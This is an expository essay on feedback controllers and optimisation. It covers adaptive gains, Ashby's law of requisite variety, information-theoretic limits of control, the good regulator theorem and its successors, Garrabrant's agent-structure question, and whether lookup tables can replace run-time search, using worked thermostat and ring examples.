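The integrator changes its total while the numbers in its rule stay the same. In adaptive control, the controller also changes those numbers as it runs. Bechhoefer describes the field as ranging from simple estimates of a plant's parameters to attempts to imitate human judgement.

People may do something similar when they move. A push on the arm can come from any direction and with any strength, so the nervous system almost never knows in advance what correction it will need. Yet *Rapid Feedback Responses* (2016) reports that these corrections start sooner than a movement that a person has prepared towards a known target. One explanation is that the nervous system has prepared its feedback gains before the push arrives. If so, the same organism produces the rule in advance and later applies it, without a separate designer.

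Some artificial controllers adapt more than their gains. *A differential Hebbian framework for biologically-plausible motor control* (Verduzco-Flores, Dorrell and De Schutter, 2020) describes feedback controllers that learn, by interacting with their environment, which errors should drive them. The basic learning rules work where the error responds to the control signal in a consistent direction, and the paper adds reinforcement learning for harder cases. A controller can also contain a real lookup table and still search. The Neurothermostat, a home heating controller described by Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier (1996), balances comfort against energy costs. It predicts when people will be at home using a neural network combined with a lookup table, and runs a search at each time step.

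Adaptation would help the controller with a gain of 0.618. After the repair made its actuator four times as strong, a deviation of 10 became −14.7 and then 21.7. Suppose the controller compares each correction with its effect. Its first correction was −6.18 and x changed by −24.7, so the actuator's strength must be 4. Solving the Riccati equation with that number gives 0.236, the gain that a designer who knew of the repair would have chosen, and the next deviation is −0.8 instead of 21.7. The method would work even if someone had wired the actuator backwards, because the estimated strength would be negative and the controller would reverse the sign of its gain. If the measurements were noisy, the controller would have to average over several steps.

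This controller calculates an optimal gain while it runs, but a designer could also solve the equation beforehand for every likely strength. The controller would then look up a gain of 0.618 for a strength of 1 and 0.236 for a strength of 4. It would still have to determine the strength, which it can do only by making a correction and measuring the effect.

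## How much of the result comes from run-time observation?

A controller that looks up a stored gain for a strength it has just measured relies on both the designer's control law and the sensor's reading. Information theory provides a common unit for the two contributions, the bit, and sets some limits on what the sensor's bits can achieve.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes regulation as a game. A disturbance determines the row of a table. The regulator detects the row and selects a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. The regulator's task is to keep the number of different outcomes small.

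One of Ashby's tables has nine rows and three columns, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. A regulator that always picks the same column therefore gets nine different outcomes. If it switches columns, it can get the same outcome from at most three rows, one in each column, so the nine rows give at least three different outcomes.

In general, the number of outcomes can't be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of moves the regulator has. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. In one of his examples, a press photographer has twenty subjects that each need a different exposure and distance, so the camera must have at least twenty settings. If the columns contain repeats, the surroundings absorb some of the disturbances by themselves and the regulator can manage with fewer moves.

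The regulator also needs information about the disturbances so that it can match its moves to them. Ashby concluded that a device's capacity as a regulator can't exceed its capacity as a communication channel. In the abstract of *What is an intelligent machine?*, he applied a similar limit to people and computers, saying that either can select appropriately, to a degree better than chance, only by receiving and processing information.

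### A limit on what feedback adds

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd derived a more precise limit in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a quantity X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Four equally likely values have an entropy of 2 bits, and a value known for certain has an entropy of zero. The limit is

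ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here X is the state of the plant before the controller acts, X′ is the state afterwards, and C is the state of the controller, which determines its action. The other terms are:

- ΔH_closed is H(X) − H(X′), the entropy that the closed loop removes.
- ΔH_open is the most entropy that any controller with the same actions could remove without sensing X.
- I(X;C) is the mutual information between plant and controller. It equals H(X) − H(X|C), the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about X.

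In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd gave a new proof of the limit on how much uncertainty a controller can remove. Once the controller has its reading, an uncertainty of H(X|C) remains on average. In the main step of the proof, which bears on the dispute about optimising, the controller then acts on the remaining possibilities as an open-loop controller would, so it can remove at most ΔH_open more. Someone who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so the total removed can't exceed ΔH_open plus what the reading contributed. Acting open-loop after each reading resembles the description of a thermostat as a series of blind strikes, each fixed by the reading just before it.

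For example, suppose it is 10 °C outdoors and the heated room is equally likely to start at any temperature between 14 and 22 °C. With the fixed 2 kW heater, the gap between the room's temperature and 20 °C halves about every seven hours. After seven hours, the possible temperatures span 4 degrees instead of 8, so the entropy has fallen by one bit. Heat leaking out of the room causes this drop without any measurement.

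The proportional loop works six times faster than the leak, so in seven hours it halves the distance six times and removes six bits. A heating schedule set in advance would shift all the possible temperatures by the same amount, so it could remove no more than the one bit that the leak removes. At least five of the six bits therefore depend on the thermometer.

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the limit for a single closed-loop action and treats repeated actions separately. In the room example, that action is the whole seven-hour course of heating, and X is only the starting temperature.

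### Four positions on a ring

A smaller example has no leak. A marker is equally likely to be at any of four positions on a ring, numbered 0 to 3, so its entropy is 2 bits. The controller can move it forward by 0, 1, 2 or 3 places, with position 0 following position 3.

| What the sensor reports | Information | Action | Possible final positions | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | Any one shift | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 bits |
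| Whether the marker is at 0–1 or 2–3 | 1 bit | Shift by 0 or by 2 | 0, 1 | 1 bit |
| The exact position | 2 bits | Shift to 0 | 0 | 2 bits |

Without a sensor, every shift leaves the four positions equally likely, and choosing the shift at random doesn't help. ΔH_open, the most entropy the controller can remove without a sensor, is therefore zero, so each bit of entropy it removes requires at least one bit of information from the sensor. The same arithmetic applies to Touchette and Lloyd's own example, in which the controller can either flip a single binary digit or leave it alone.

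A faulty sensor provides less information. If the one-bit sensor reports the wrong half of the ring 10% of the time, its reading carries only 0.53 bits about the marker's position. The controller then leaves the marker at position 2 or 3 in 10% of runs and removes 0.53 bits.

### Eight bits once, two bits every run

With the exact sensor, the control law is a table with four rows, one for each position, and each row holds one of four shifts. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 such tables, and only one always brings the marker to position 0, so picking it out takes 8 bits. In a 1953 entry in *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, Ashby gives the same count for any machine in which each of n states leads to one next state. Someone has to supply n log₂ n bits to specify such a machine, which is 8 bits when n is 4.

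So the designer supplies 8 bits once, and the running controller removes 2 bits from the marker's position each time something scrambles it. If we divided credit by counting bits, design's share would depend on how long the device ran. Design would get 80% after one run, but the controller's total reaches 8 bits after four runs and 2,000 bits after a thousand.

The 8 bits measure the choice among tables, and the 2 bits measure uncertainty about the marker's position. They add up to 10 bits, but the entropy of the marker's position was never more than 2 bits. The 8-bit figure also depends on what the designer already knew. An engineer who knew that the shift must be some constant minus the reading would have only four tables to choose from, and would need 2 bits to pick the same one.

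Ashby considered a related problem in the same journal. He wrote that when a designer is only partly responsible for a machine, the fraction is meaningful only if no variety is lost in the "transduction", the process that turns inputs into outputs. Suppose one person fills in two rows of the table and a colleague fills in the other two. Each has supplied 4 of the 8 bits, so each is responsible for half. But if both propose a number for the same row and the larger one is entered, they have supplied four bits for a row that can hold only two, and there is no definite answer to how much each contributed to the entry.

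A controller loses variety whenever it runs. The 256 tables and four starting positions make 1,024 combinations, which lead to only four final positions. So by Ashby's condition, no definite fraction of the final position is due to the table.

We can measure the effect of changing one contribution while keeping the other fixed. Suppose a room's temperature error has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, both follow a bell curve, and the controller can correct the temperature in one step. By Touchette and Lloyd's formulas for a proportional controller of this kind, the reading carries 1.16 bits of information about the error. If the controller subtracts the whole measured error, it removes 1 bit of uncertainty, because the thermometer's noise becomes the new error. If it subtracts 80% of the measured error, it removes the full 1.16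 bits. If it subtracts twice the measured error, the room's temperature ends up half a bit more uncertain than before. The reading carries the same information in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from the gain the designer chose.

Entropy reduction also doesn't measure whether the controller achieves its goal. On the ring with the exact sensor, a table chosen at random removes 0.68 bits of entropy on average, and all but 24 of the 256 tables remove some. But a random table brings the marker to position 0 only a quarter of the time on average, which is no better than doing nothing. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control takes more than limiting entropy, though they regard the ability to limit it as a prerequisite. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broader class of costs.

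### Ten bits that move a thousand switches

In 2023, John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can make possible. He measured optimisation by giving a device a random goal and asking how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. A device that can bring about any of four outcomes on demand scores 2 bits. Wentworth conjectured that observing n bits could raise the score by at most n bits.

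The conjecture is false. In one counterexample, a panel of 1,000 switches responds only to a device that enters a random 10-bit code. A device that can't see the code has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing it, so it scores about 0.98 bits on average. A device that can see the code sets every switch as it likes and scores 1,000 bits. Observing 10 bits therefore adds about 999 bits to the score.

This is within the limit Touchette and Lloyd proved, though it seems to contradict their summary that each bit of information removes at most one additional bit of entropy. Suppose the switches start in random positions and the task is to turn them all off. The device that can't see the code again removes 0.98 bits, and the one that can removes 1,000. But ΔH_open in their formula is a maximum over every possible starting distribution, including one in which the code is always the same. A device with no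 sensor could then have the code built in and remove 1,000 bits, so the limit for the device that reads the code is 1,010 bits.

The one-for-one summary is thus correct only if the comparison is with the best that an open-loop controller could do in any situation. Most people would want a comparison with an open-loop controller in the *same* situation, and for that the summary can be badly wrong. The two comparisons agree for the ring because no shift removes entropy by itself.

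Wentworth then asked whether there was another ceiling. If the code were only one bit long, a guess would succeed half the time, so the score would be 500 bits without the observation and 1,000 with it. For a while he expected doubling to be about the most that one bit could achieve. But doubling can't be the limit in every case, since one bit of sensing takes the controller on the ring from zero bits to one. Another participant expected no fixed ceiling.

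Some readers felt that the lock was a cheat because somebody had arranged for a short code to have a large effect. Another reader answered that this isn't peculiar to locks. Knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser, takes few bits and lets people produce a great deal of food. Someone replied that this is knowledge of how the world works, not of its present state. This distinction is close to the one between what a designer knows and what a sensor measures. The code is a fact about the present, but its connection to the switches existed beforehand.

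A later article, *Do-Divergence*, returns to the problem using Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts molecules by watching them and opening or shutting a door. The article separates the demon's observations from its actions and looks for a bound that doesn't depend on the underlying physics. A standard inequality gives one such bound by comparing the real device with a blind copy, which takes each action as often as the real device does but ignores the observations. The bound uses the ratio of each outcome's probability with the real device to its probability with the copy. The base-two logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the outcomes that the real device produces, can't exceed the mutual information between observations and actions.

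On this measure the lock is no longer an exception. Seeing the code raises the chance of unlocking the panel from 1 in 1,024 to certainty, a gain of exactly 10 bits. The observation accounts for the panel opening, but whoever built the lock decided that opening it would free 1,000 switches.

### Whether reading a sensor is optimising

The precomputation view is right that the table for the ring held every shift before the first run, and that the run added only a fact, such as that the marker was at position 3. But without a sensor to supply that fact, the controller will leave the marker equally likely to be anywhere, however long the engineer works on the design. Any version of the view that attributes the final order to design alone is therefore wrong, at least where the plant doesn't settle by itself.

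People who hold the goal-seeking view can credit those 2 bits to the running loop, and Ashby would probably have agreed. He described goal-seeking processes as those with high powers of appropriate selection, and selecting the right shift for each position is a small example. People who hold the dependence view can point out that the figures vary greatly with the comparison. The same ten bits of observation were worth 999 bits on one measure and 10 on another.

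Defenders of precomputation can reasonably reply that reading a sensor is not optimising. A thermometer on a wall takes in as much information as the one in a thermostat, and nobody thinks it optimises the room. Touchette and Lloyd similarly distinguish between measuring, which reduces uncertainty only for someone who knows the result, and acting on the plant, which a controller must do to reduce uncertainty for everyone. The thermostat does more than the thermometer because it acts, but it acts by applying a rule to a reading, which the defenders say is not enough to make it an optimiser.

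Counting bits can't settle whether a controller is an optimiser or a lookup table. Suppose a second controller on the ring has no table, but simulates all four shifts and picks the one that brings the marker to position 0. It needs the same 2 bits from the sensor and removes the same 2 bits from the marker's position. The search adds nothing to the count because the sensor reading already determines its answer. Similarly, a chess program that calculates for an hour receives no more information about the board than one that moves at once. If run-time optimisation were measured by information received, searching would add nothing to it, and few people on either side would accept that.

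## Does every working controller have an optimisation behind it?

Only one of the 256 possible tables for the marker on the ring always brings it to position 0. With a hundred positions and a hundred possible shifts, only one table in 10²⁰⁰ would. Anyone who found a controller using that table would doubt that it had been chosen by luck. Working controllers are such a small fraction of the possible ones that something must apparently have optimised earlier, even if the controller does no optimising as it runs.

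In 2019, Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, asked a general version of this question, whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* explains that people usually mean an architecture with some search procedure. A giant lookup table, such as Block's conversation machine, seems to be a counterexample. Garrabrant replied that it is not a direct one, since an agent-like search may be the only way to produce the table. His fuller conjecture allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to someone's attention. He doubted that anyone could define the terms in a way that made the conjecture both true and useful, but thought it worth trying.

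### Gains that nobody optimised

Working feedback loops are much more common than working tables. If the heater and thermometer respond without delay, any positive gain makes the proportional heater better than the fixed one. Someone who knew nothing about heating and chose the sign of the gain by tossing a coin would get a useful heater half the time, so the choice takes one bit, compared with 8 bits for the table on the ring.

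A controller with many parts seems less likely to have been found by luck, but the rarity of a working design is a poor guide to how much searching its maker did. Kennaway's simulated robot had 44 proportional controllers. If each needed only the right sign, one combination in about 18 trillion would work, but a builder who could test each joint separately would need at most 44 tests to find it.

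Engineers often set gains by rules of thumb. The best known come from *Optimum Settings for Automatic Controllers*, a 1942 paper by John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols. For a proportional controller, an operator raises the gain until the loop oscillates steadily, then halves it. With the simple plant used earlier, where the next x is x + u, a gain of 2 makes a deviation of 10 alternate between 10 and −10, so the rule gives a gain of 1. With the earlier penalty of x² + u² per step, the total penalty for a gain of 1 is about 24% higher than for the best gain, 0.618.

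Ziegler and Nichols based their rules on trials that compared settings. They wanted each swing to be about a quarter of the size of the one before, rather than to minimise that penalty, and their trials used different equipment from the plant an operator tunes with the rules. The operator finds out only where that plant starts to oscillate.

A gain can also be a guess. Suppose someone chooses 0.5 because it is a round number, without comparing it with any other value, and it works. Garrabrant's conjecture can still accommodate this case if many people guess, the bad guesses are discarded, and we see only the controllers that work. But this selection explains why we are looking at this controller, not how it got a good gain.

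### Bacteria, daisies and rocks

The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by swimming in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction. When the concentration of an attractive chemical rises, it tumbles less. If the concentration then stays high, the tumbling returns to its old rate, which leaves the cell ready to respond to the next change. Yi, Huang and colleagues showed in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000) that an integrator can explain this return. In simplified form,

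rate of change of M = r − b × activity

Here M is the number of methyl groups attached to the cell's receptors, activity is the receptor signal that makes the cell tumble, and r and b are positive constants. Adding attractant reduces the activity, so methyl groups build up and raise it again. M stops changing only when the activity equals r/b, whatever the concentration of attractant. M therefore works like the heater's running total. If r doubles, the activity settles at a new level, but still returns to that level exactly.

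Natural selection is the obvious candidate for the optimisation behind this loop, but it selects between whole organisms, not between values of r and b. It also wastes a lot of evidence. One reader in the 2009 discussion pointed out that an excellent mutation can die with the first organism that carries it. The integrator alone is not enough to show that selection favoured exact adaptation, since it may have spread for some other reason.

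A commenter asked Garrabrant about the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. Perhaps the wasp is part of a larger agent whose search took place over the lives of ancestral wasps. Garrabrant wanted a definition broad enough to include evolution, although he suspected that evolution alone might not produce much more than Sphex-like behaviour. Under a definition this broad, the bacterium fits the conjecture, but "search" no longer implies that anything represented a goal or predicted an outcome.

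Some feedback was neither designed nor selected to regulate anything. Andrew Watson and James Lovelock published a simulated example in 1983, in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*. Their imaginary planet, Daisyworld, has black daisies that absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, and white daisies that reflect it. Both kinds grow best at 22.5 °C. While the sun is dim, black daisies do better and warm the planet. As the sun brightens, white daisies take over and cool it. The planet stays fairly close to 22.5 °C over a wide range of solar brightness, although the daisies are only competing for space and no process selects planets for stable temperatures.

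Critics have replied that the regulation depends on what Watson and Lovelock put into the model. When Robertson and Robinson let the daisies' preferred temperature evolve in 1998, the daisies adapted to whatever temperature they found, and the regulation broke down. Lenton and Lovelock answered in 2000 that real organisms can't adapt without limit, and that regulation returns once the model includes such limits. Watson and Lovelock were also looking for a planet that regulated itself when they designed Daisyworld. The model is therefore good evidence that regulation can arise without selection for it, but we can't infer much from it about how often that happens.

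Rocks provide a cleaner example. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and the weathering of rock removes it, faster when the climate is warmer. Walker, Hays and Kasting proposed in 1981 that this stabilises the Earth's temperature over very long periods. If weathering depended only on temperature, then

rate of change of carbon dioxide = volcanic supply − weathering

and the amount of carbon dioxide could settle only at the temperature where weathering matched the supply, however bright the sun was. This is the same kind of integrator as the bacterium's. Real weathering depends on other things too, so the regulation is imperfect, but nobody had to tune it.

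One could still find a selection process here, because nobody would be around to study the Earth if its climate had become uninhabitable. But this process only filters which planets have observers, without generating better planets or improving ours. If such a filter counts as the optimisation behind a controller, the conjecture is almost impossible to refute, since anything that anyone examines has passed some filter.

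### Optimal for some cost

Another way to look for a hidden optimisation is to take a control law and ask what cost, if any, it minimises. This is the inverse of the usual problem, which is to find the best control law for a given cost. The engineer Rudolf Kalman studied the inverse problem in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964).

For the plant where the next x is x + u, let the penalty at each step be x² + w × u², where w is the price of fuel. The Riccati calculation then settles at a p that satisfies p² = p + w, and the best gain k is 1/p. Solving for w gives

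w = (1 − k) / k²

| Gain | Fuel price that would make it the best gain |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.618 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.22 |

So the guess of 0.5 is exactly optimal for the cost x² + 2u². From a starting deviation of 10, its total cost is 200, compared with 206.3 for a gain of 0.4 and 204.8 for 0.6. The person who guessed 0.5 didn't calculate this and may never have thought about the price of fuel.

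A gain of 1.5 also brings x to zero, but no positive fuel price makes it optimal. It takes x from 10 to −5, 2.5 and −1.25, while a gain of 0.5 takes it to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The deviations are the same size at every step, but the larger gain uses three times as much correction. A controller can therefore work without being optimal for any cost function of this form.

Kalman found a general test for whether a stable control law minimises some quadratic cost, for continuous-time linear plants with one input. Roughly, it does if the feedback doesn't amplify disturbances at any frequency. The proportional heater meets this condition. On a 10 °C day, its gain of 1 kW per degree minimises the total over time of (T − 20)² + 0.71 × (P − 2)², even though the gain was chosen only because 1 is a round number.

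If any cost function is allowed, every controller minimises one. For example, the rule u = −1.5x minimises the cost function (u + 1.5x)², which is zero only when the controller follows the rule. Finding a cost function that a controller minimises is therefore no evidence that anyone minimised it. It would be better evidence if the cost function matched something known independently, such as the price of fuel.

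### What a gain records about its designer

Even when a designer has calculated a gain from a model of the plant, the model can't be recovered from the controller, because different assumptions can lead to the same gain. Suppose a correction of u moves x by s × u, where s is the strength of the actuator. A gain of 0.5 is then optimal whenever the fuel price w equals 4 − 2s. A designer who believed that the strength was 1 and the price 2 would therefore have built the same controller as one who believed that the strength was 1.5 and the price 1.

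A participant in the 2009 discussion who defended the idea of implicit models said that to work out what a linear controller implicitly assumes about its plant and disturbances, you need to know the cost it is supposed to minimise and the setpoints it is supposed to follow. To work out the implicit cost, you need to know the plant, because the same controller can be optimal for several different problems.

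The participant also made a stronger argument, based on the equivalence between the best linear controller and an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Someone who knew the problem could translate the controller's state into the reasoner's beliefs and back. The participant concluded that the controller and the plant together already did all the information processing that affected the reasoner's actions.

Kennaway responded to talk of implicit models by saying that a hammer is not a model of a nail. He accepted that the bent metal strip in a thermostat could count as a trivial model of the temperature, but a thermometer has the same strip and controls nothing. The thermostat works because of its rule for switching on and off, and he said this rule doesn't correspond to anything outside the thermostat.

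The equivalence holds only for a controller that is optimal for the problem in question, and it doesn't show that a hand-picked gain contains beliefs. Because one gain fits many combinations of plant and cost function, most of what the designer believed can't be recovered from the device.

### The good regulator theorem

The most famous argument that regulators need models is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They consider a system whose state S varies at random and a regulator that responds with an action R. S and R together determine an outcome Z. The best regulators make the entropy of Z as low as possible.

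Suppose it is 0 °C outdoors on half of all days and 10 °C on the rest, and a heater can sense which. On mild days it supplies 2 kW. On cold days it supplies either 2 or 4 kW, chosen at random with equal probability. If each day is long enough for the room to settle, the room ends up at 20 °C on three-quarters of days and 10 °C on the others, so the entropy of its final temperature is 0.81 bits. Shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one lowers the entropy. If the heater always supplies 4 kW on cold days, the room ends up at 20 °C every day and the entropy is zero.

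The general proof uses the same step. If a regulator responds to one state with a mixture of actions that lead to different outcomes, shifting probability towards the more likely outcome always lowers the entropy, so the regulator wasn't one of the best. If the mixed actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator may be one of the best, but the mixing is unnecessary. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always takes the same action in a given state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states.

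Most people mean more than this by a model. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), said the theorem's original paper had possibly "the most misleading title and summary" of any maths paper he had seen. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the function can even be constant, in which case the regulator does the same thing whatever state the system is in. The popular reading persists, for example in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which argues that regulation is not enough for consciousness but grants that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense".

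The theorem is also limited because it measures success by entropy, which does not depend on how far the temperature is from the target. With the two kinds of day above, the fixed heater and the proportional heater both score 1 bit because each produces two equally likely temperatures, although the proportional heater keeps the temperature much closer to 20 °C.

Kennaway raised a more basic objection in the comments on Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024). A room thermostat measures Z, the room's temperature, not S, the weather. He therefore thought the theorem doesn't apply to it, or to any other controller that measures the variable it controls.

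Conant and Ashby considered such controllers and claimed that the theorem covers them. They regarded control by error as primitive, because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond. They contrasted it with a cow in a stream of icy air. Sensors in the cow's skin detect the cold before its blood cools, and the temperature in its brain rises. The cow responds to a fall in blood temperature only as a backup.

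Harwood replied to Kennaway that a feedback loop can be divided into a series of short steps, each with its own S, R and Z. Kennaway objected that a thermostat has no time steps, and that even if the loop is divided, the regulator should get its information from the previous outcome. If S is the room's temperature at the start of each step, the theorem could apply, but it would show only that the heater responds to each reading in a fixed way, which is obvious from its formula. If S is the weather, the thermostat has no direct access to it. The theorem doesn't show, on either reading, that the thermostat contains a model of the house.

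Harwood later proved a version for regulators with incomplete information, in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025). The regulator observes only X, which is probabilistically related to S, and the outcome can be random too. A regulator that minimises entropy without unnecessary complexity still responds to each observation with a single action. It also responds identically to any two observations that imply the same probabilities for S. For example, a heater that receives the outdoor temperature and the sensor's serial number should ignore the serial number. Such a regulator *behaves* as if it first worked out the probabilities and then chose an action using only those. Harwood emphasises that the result tells us only about the regulator's behaviour, and that any internal structure compatible with that behaviour is possible.

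### Newer theorems about models

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, avoid this difficulty by treating the model as an observer's interpretation. The observer assigns each internal state of the device a set of possible environments, which are called the device's "beliefs". These beliefs must change as a person's knowledge would after the same actions and readings, except that the device may forget things. Virgo and colleagues prove that such an assignment exists for anything that can keep itself and its environment within some acceptable set of states, at least when it starts from a suitable state.

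Virgo and colleagues' theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so it can be interpreted as having a single belief that never changes, which is that all is well with the door. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial, and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. The heater with a running total is somewhere in between, since its settled total reflects how much heat the weather requires. Conant and Ashby had told designers to start by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues don't draw that conclusion from their theorem.

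One reader in 2009 suggested that a controller has a model of its environment if knowing the controller allows a shorter description of the environment. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, uses nearly the same definition. He treats the world and the regulator as programs and compares the shortest possible description of the world's output with the regulator on and off. Call the number of bits saved Δ, and let M be the number of bits that knowing the regulator saves in describing the world. Ruffini proves that

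probability of this world and regulator, given the output ≤ C × 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant and shorter programs are more probable to begin with. Each bit by which M falls short of Δ halves the limit.

This implies little about a particular device, as an ordinary heater shows. Suppose that in an irregular winter, an unheated room's temperature record would take 10,000 bits to describe. A good heater keeps the room steady enough that the record takes 100 bits, so Δ is 9,900. If the heater's rule takes only 200 bits to write down, knowing it can't save much more than 200 bits in describing the winter, so M is about 9,700 bits less than Δ. By the theorem, this pairing of heater and winter is extremely improbable among randomly drawn programs, but such a heater can still exist. The winter was already improbable by that standard because its description is so long.

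Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by assuming a much more capable device. Their agent can pursue many different goals, including ones that take many steps, and it succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent would. They show how to recover the probabilities that govern its environment from its choices alone. To estimate an action's chance of success, they offer the agent two goals: at most k successes in 100 tries, or more than k. If the true chance is 30%, a good agent will switch from the second goal to the first when k is about 30. For an agent whose success rate is always at least 90% of the best possible, their formula limits the error of this estimate to about 5 percentage points.

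They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The estimates improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or can't observe everything, and showed that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough.

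None of this applies to a thermostat, which has one kind of goal and no sequences to plan. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve in the next step without its choices revealing anything about the environment's probabilities.

Their theorem applies to a lookup table as long as it lists a good action for every goal and every history, because they infer the model from the agent's choices, and a table can make the same choices as a planner. Such a table would also best support Garrabrant's remark. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with the length of the sequences, so nobody could fill in the table by guessing, as someone might guess a gain of 0.5.

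## When is it worth optimising at run time?

A designer who calculates the rows of a table instead of guessing them still has to store them all. If a controller has a finite number of possible readings and a finite working life, calculating and storing the whole table is always possible in principle, so the practical question is how much computation and storage that takes.

Suppose a controller's sensor has ten possible readings, and the controller takes one reading a minute for 100 minutes. If the best action can depend on everything the sensor has reported so far, the table needs ten rows for the first minute, 100 for the second, 1,000 for the third and so on. That adds up to about 10¹⁰⁰ rows, while the known universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. *The Structure of Agents (Russell Norvig)*, Alex's notes on a standard AI textbook, gives a figure of 10¹⁵⁰ rows for a chess table.

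The heater with a running total avoids this problem. If it rounds the total to one of 400 values, ten possible readings give a list of 4,000 rows, which is enough however long the heater runs. The list can be this short because any two histories that lead to the same reading and total call for the same action. The designer of such a controller has to know which information about the past it can safely discard.

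### Ruling out a table by its size

A device can't be a lookup table if it gives the right answer in more cases than it has room to store. Alfred Harwood works out the limit in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. He lets the table compress its entries by giving each input and output a short code, but it must still contain an entry for every input.

Suppose someone tests a device on m inputs, and all the inputs and outputs are different. A table would then have 2m entries, each with its own code. Codes stored one after another without gaps can't all be very short, or the device couldn't tell where one ends and the next begins. Their total length is smallest when each has log₂(2m) bits, so

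size of the table ≥ 2m × log₂(2m) bits

Four input-output pairs, for example, make eight entries of 3 bits each, or 24 bits. The lower limit on table size is 9,989 bits for 501 pairs and 10,011 for 502, so a 10,000-bit program that gives the correct output for 502 such inputs isn't a lookup table. A real table would be larger than the limit because the device also needs instructions for decoding and searching it. If many inputs share an output, the table can use a shorter code for that output, so a tester should choose inputs with varied outputs.

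The heater's seven-row list needs at least 14 × log₂(14), or about 53 bits. The formula 2+(20−T), typed as eight characters, takes 64 bits, so its size doesn't rule out a list. With readings in tenths of a degree from 16 to 22 °C, the list has 61 rows and needs at least 846 bits, while the formula still takes 64. A controller can be smaller than the minimum for a list without doing a search, since the formula uses only one subtraction and one addition.

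One reader objected that programs lie on a spectrum between calculating and looking up. A program might find the last digit of its input and look that up in a ten-row table. Another might be able to check an answer but not work one out, so it tries every possible answer. Harwood agreed, but said that in a table, however compressed, one can point to the part that stores a particular input and its output. In the last-digit program, one row serves any number of inputs, so the program captures something general about the function. The program that tries every answer is a search. Its code can be very short, but it may take a very long time to run.

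Another reader thought that calculating a function is just a very good way to compress its table, and that which algorithm a device uses matters more than whether it uses a table. Harwood answered that a finite table must fail on any input it doesn't list. Unless the table can list every possible input, it will eventually behave differently from a program that calculates the function.

### The dispute over universal plans

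AI researchers argued about a similar trade-off in the late 1980s. A conventional robot plan is a sequence of actions from a known starting point, and the plan may be useless if something unexpected happens halfway through. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed that a planner should instead work out in advance how the robot would react in each situation it might meet. He called the result a universal plan, and events would determine which parts of it the robot used.

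Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that such plans would be too big. If a robot has n sensors that each report yes or no, and every combination is possible, it can meet 2ⁿ situations. Even if it only has to decide whether to act, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different plans. Ginsberg compared this with the number of circuits that an engineer could build from g simple logic gates, which is at most

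16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

because there are 16 types of gate, and each gate's two inputs and the robot's one actuator can connect to any of g + n signals. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit. By this count, a typical plan for 20 sensors needs about 31,000 gates, and one for 40 sensors needs about 15 billion.

This is the size of a plan picked at random, and a useful plan might be much simpler. Ginsberg doubted it would be, because sensible decisions can depend on many details. Schoppers had imagined a baby who kept moving the blocks a robot was trying to stack. Ginsberg said a person wouldn't keep putting the same block back forever. They might carry two blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom, and their choice might depend on whose baby it was. However, he accepted that a robot could have plans for all the reasonably likely contingencies. It would then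 have to replan when something unlikely happened, or be permanently limited by its design.

Ginsberg's other example was a set of nine blocks that a robot must stack to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 362,880 possible arrangements, and the robot needs an action for each. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, answered with Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of labelled blocks. Its central circuit has 152 gates. Chapman showed the program working with 45 blocks and said that it acts correctly in all of their roughly 10⁵⁶ arrangements.

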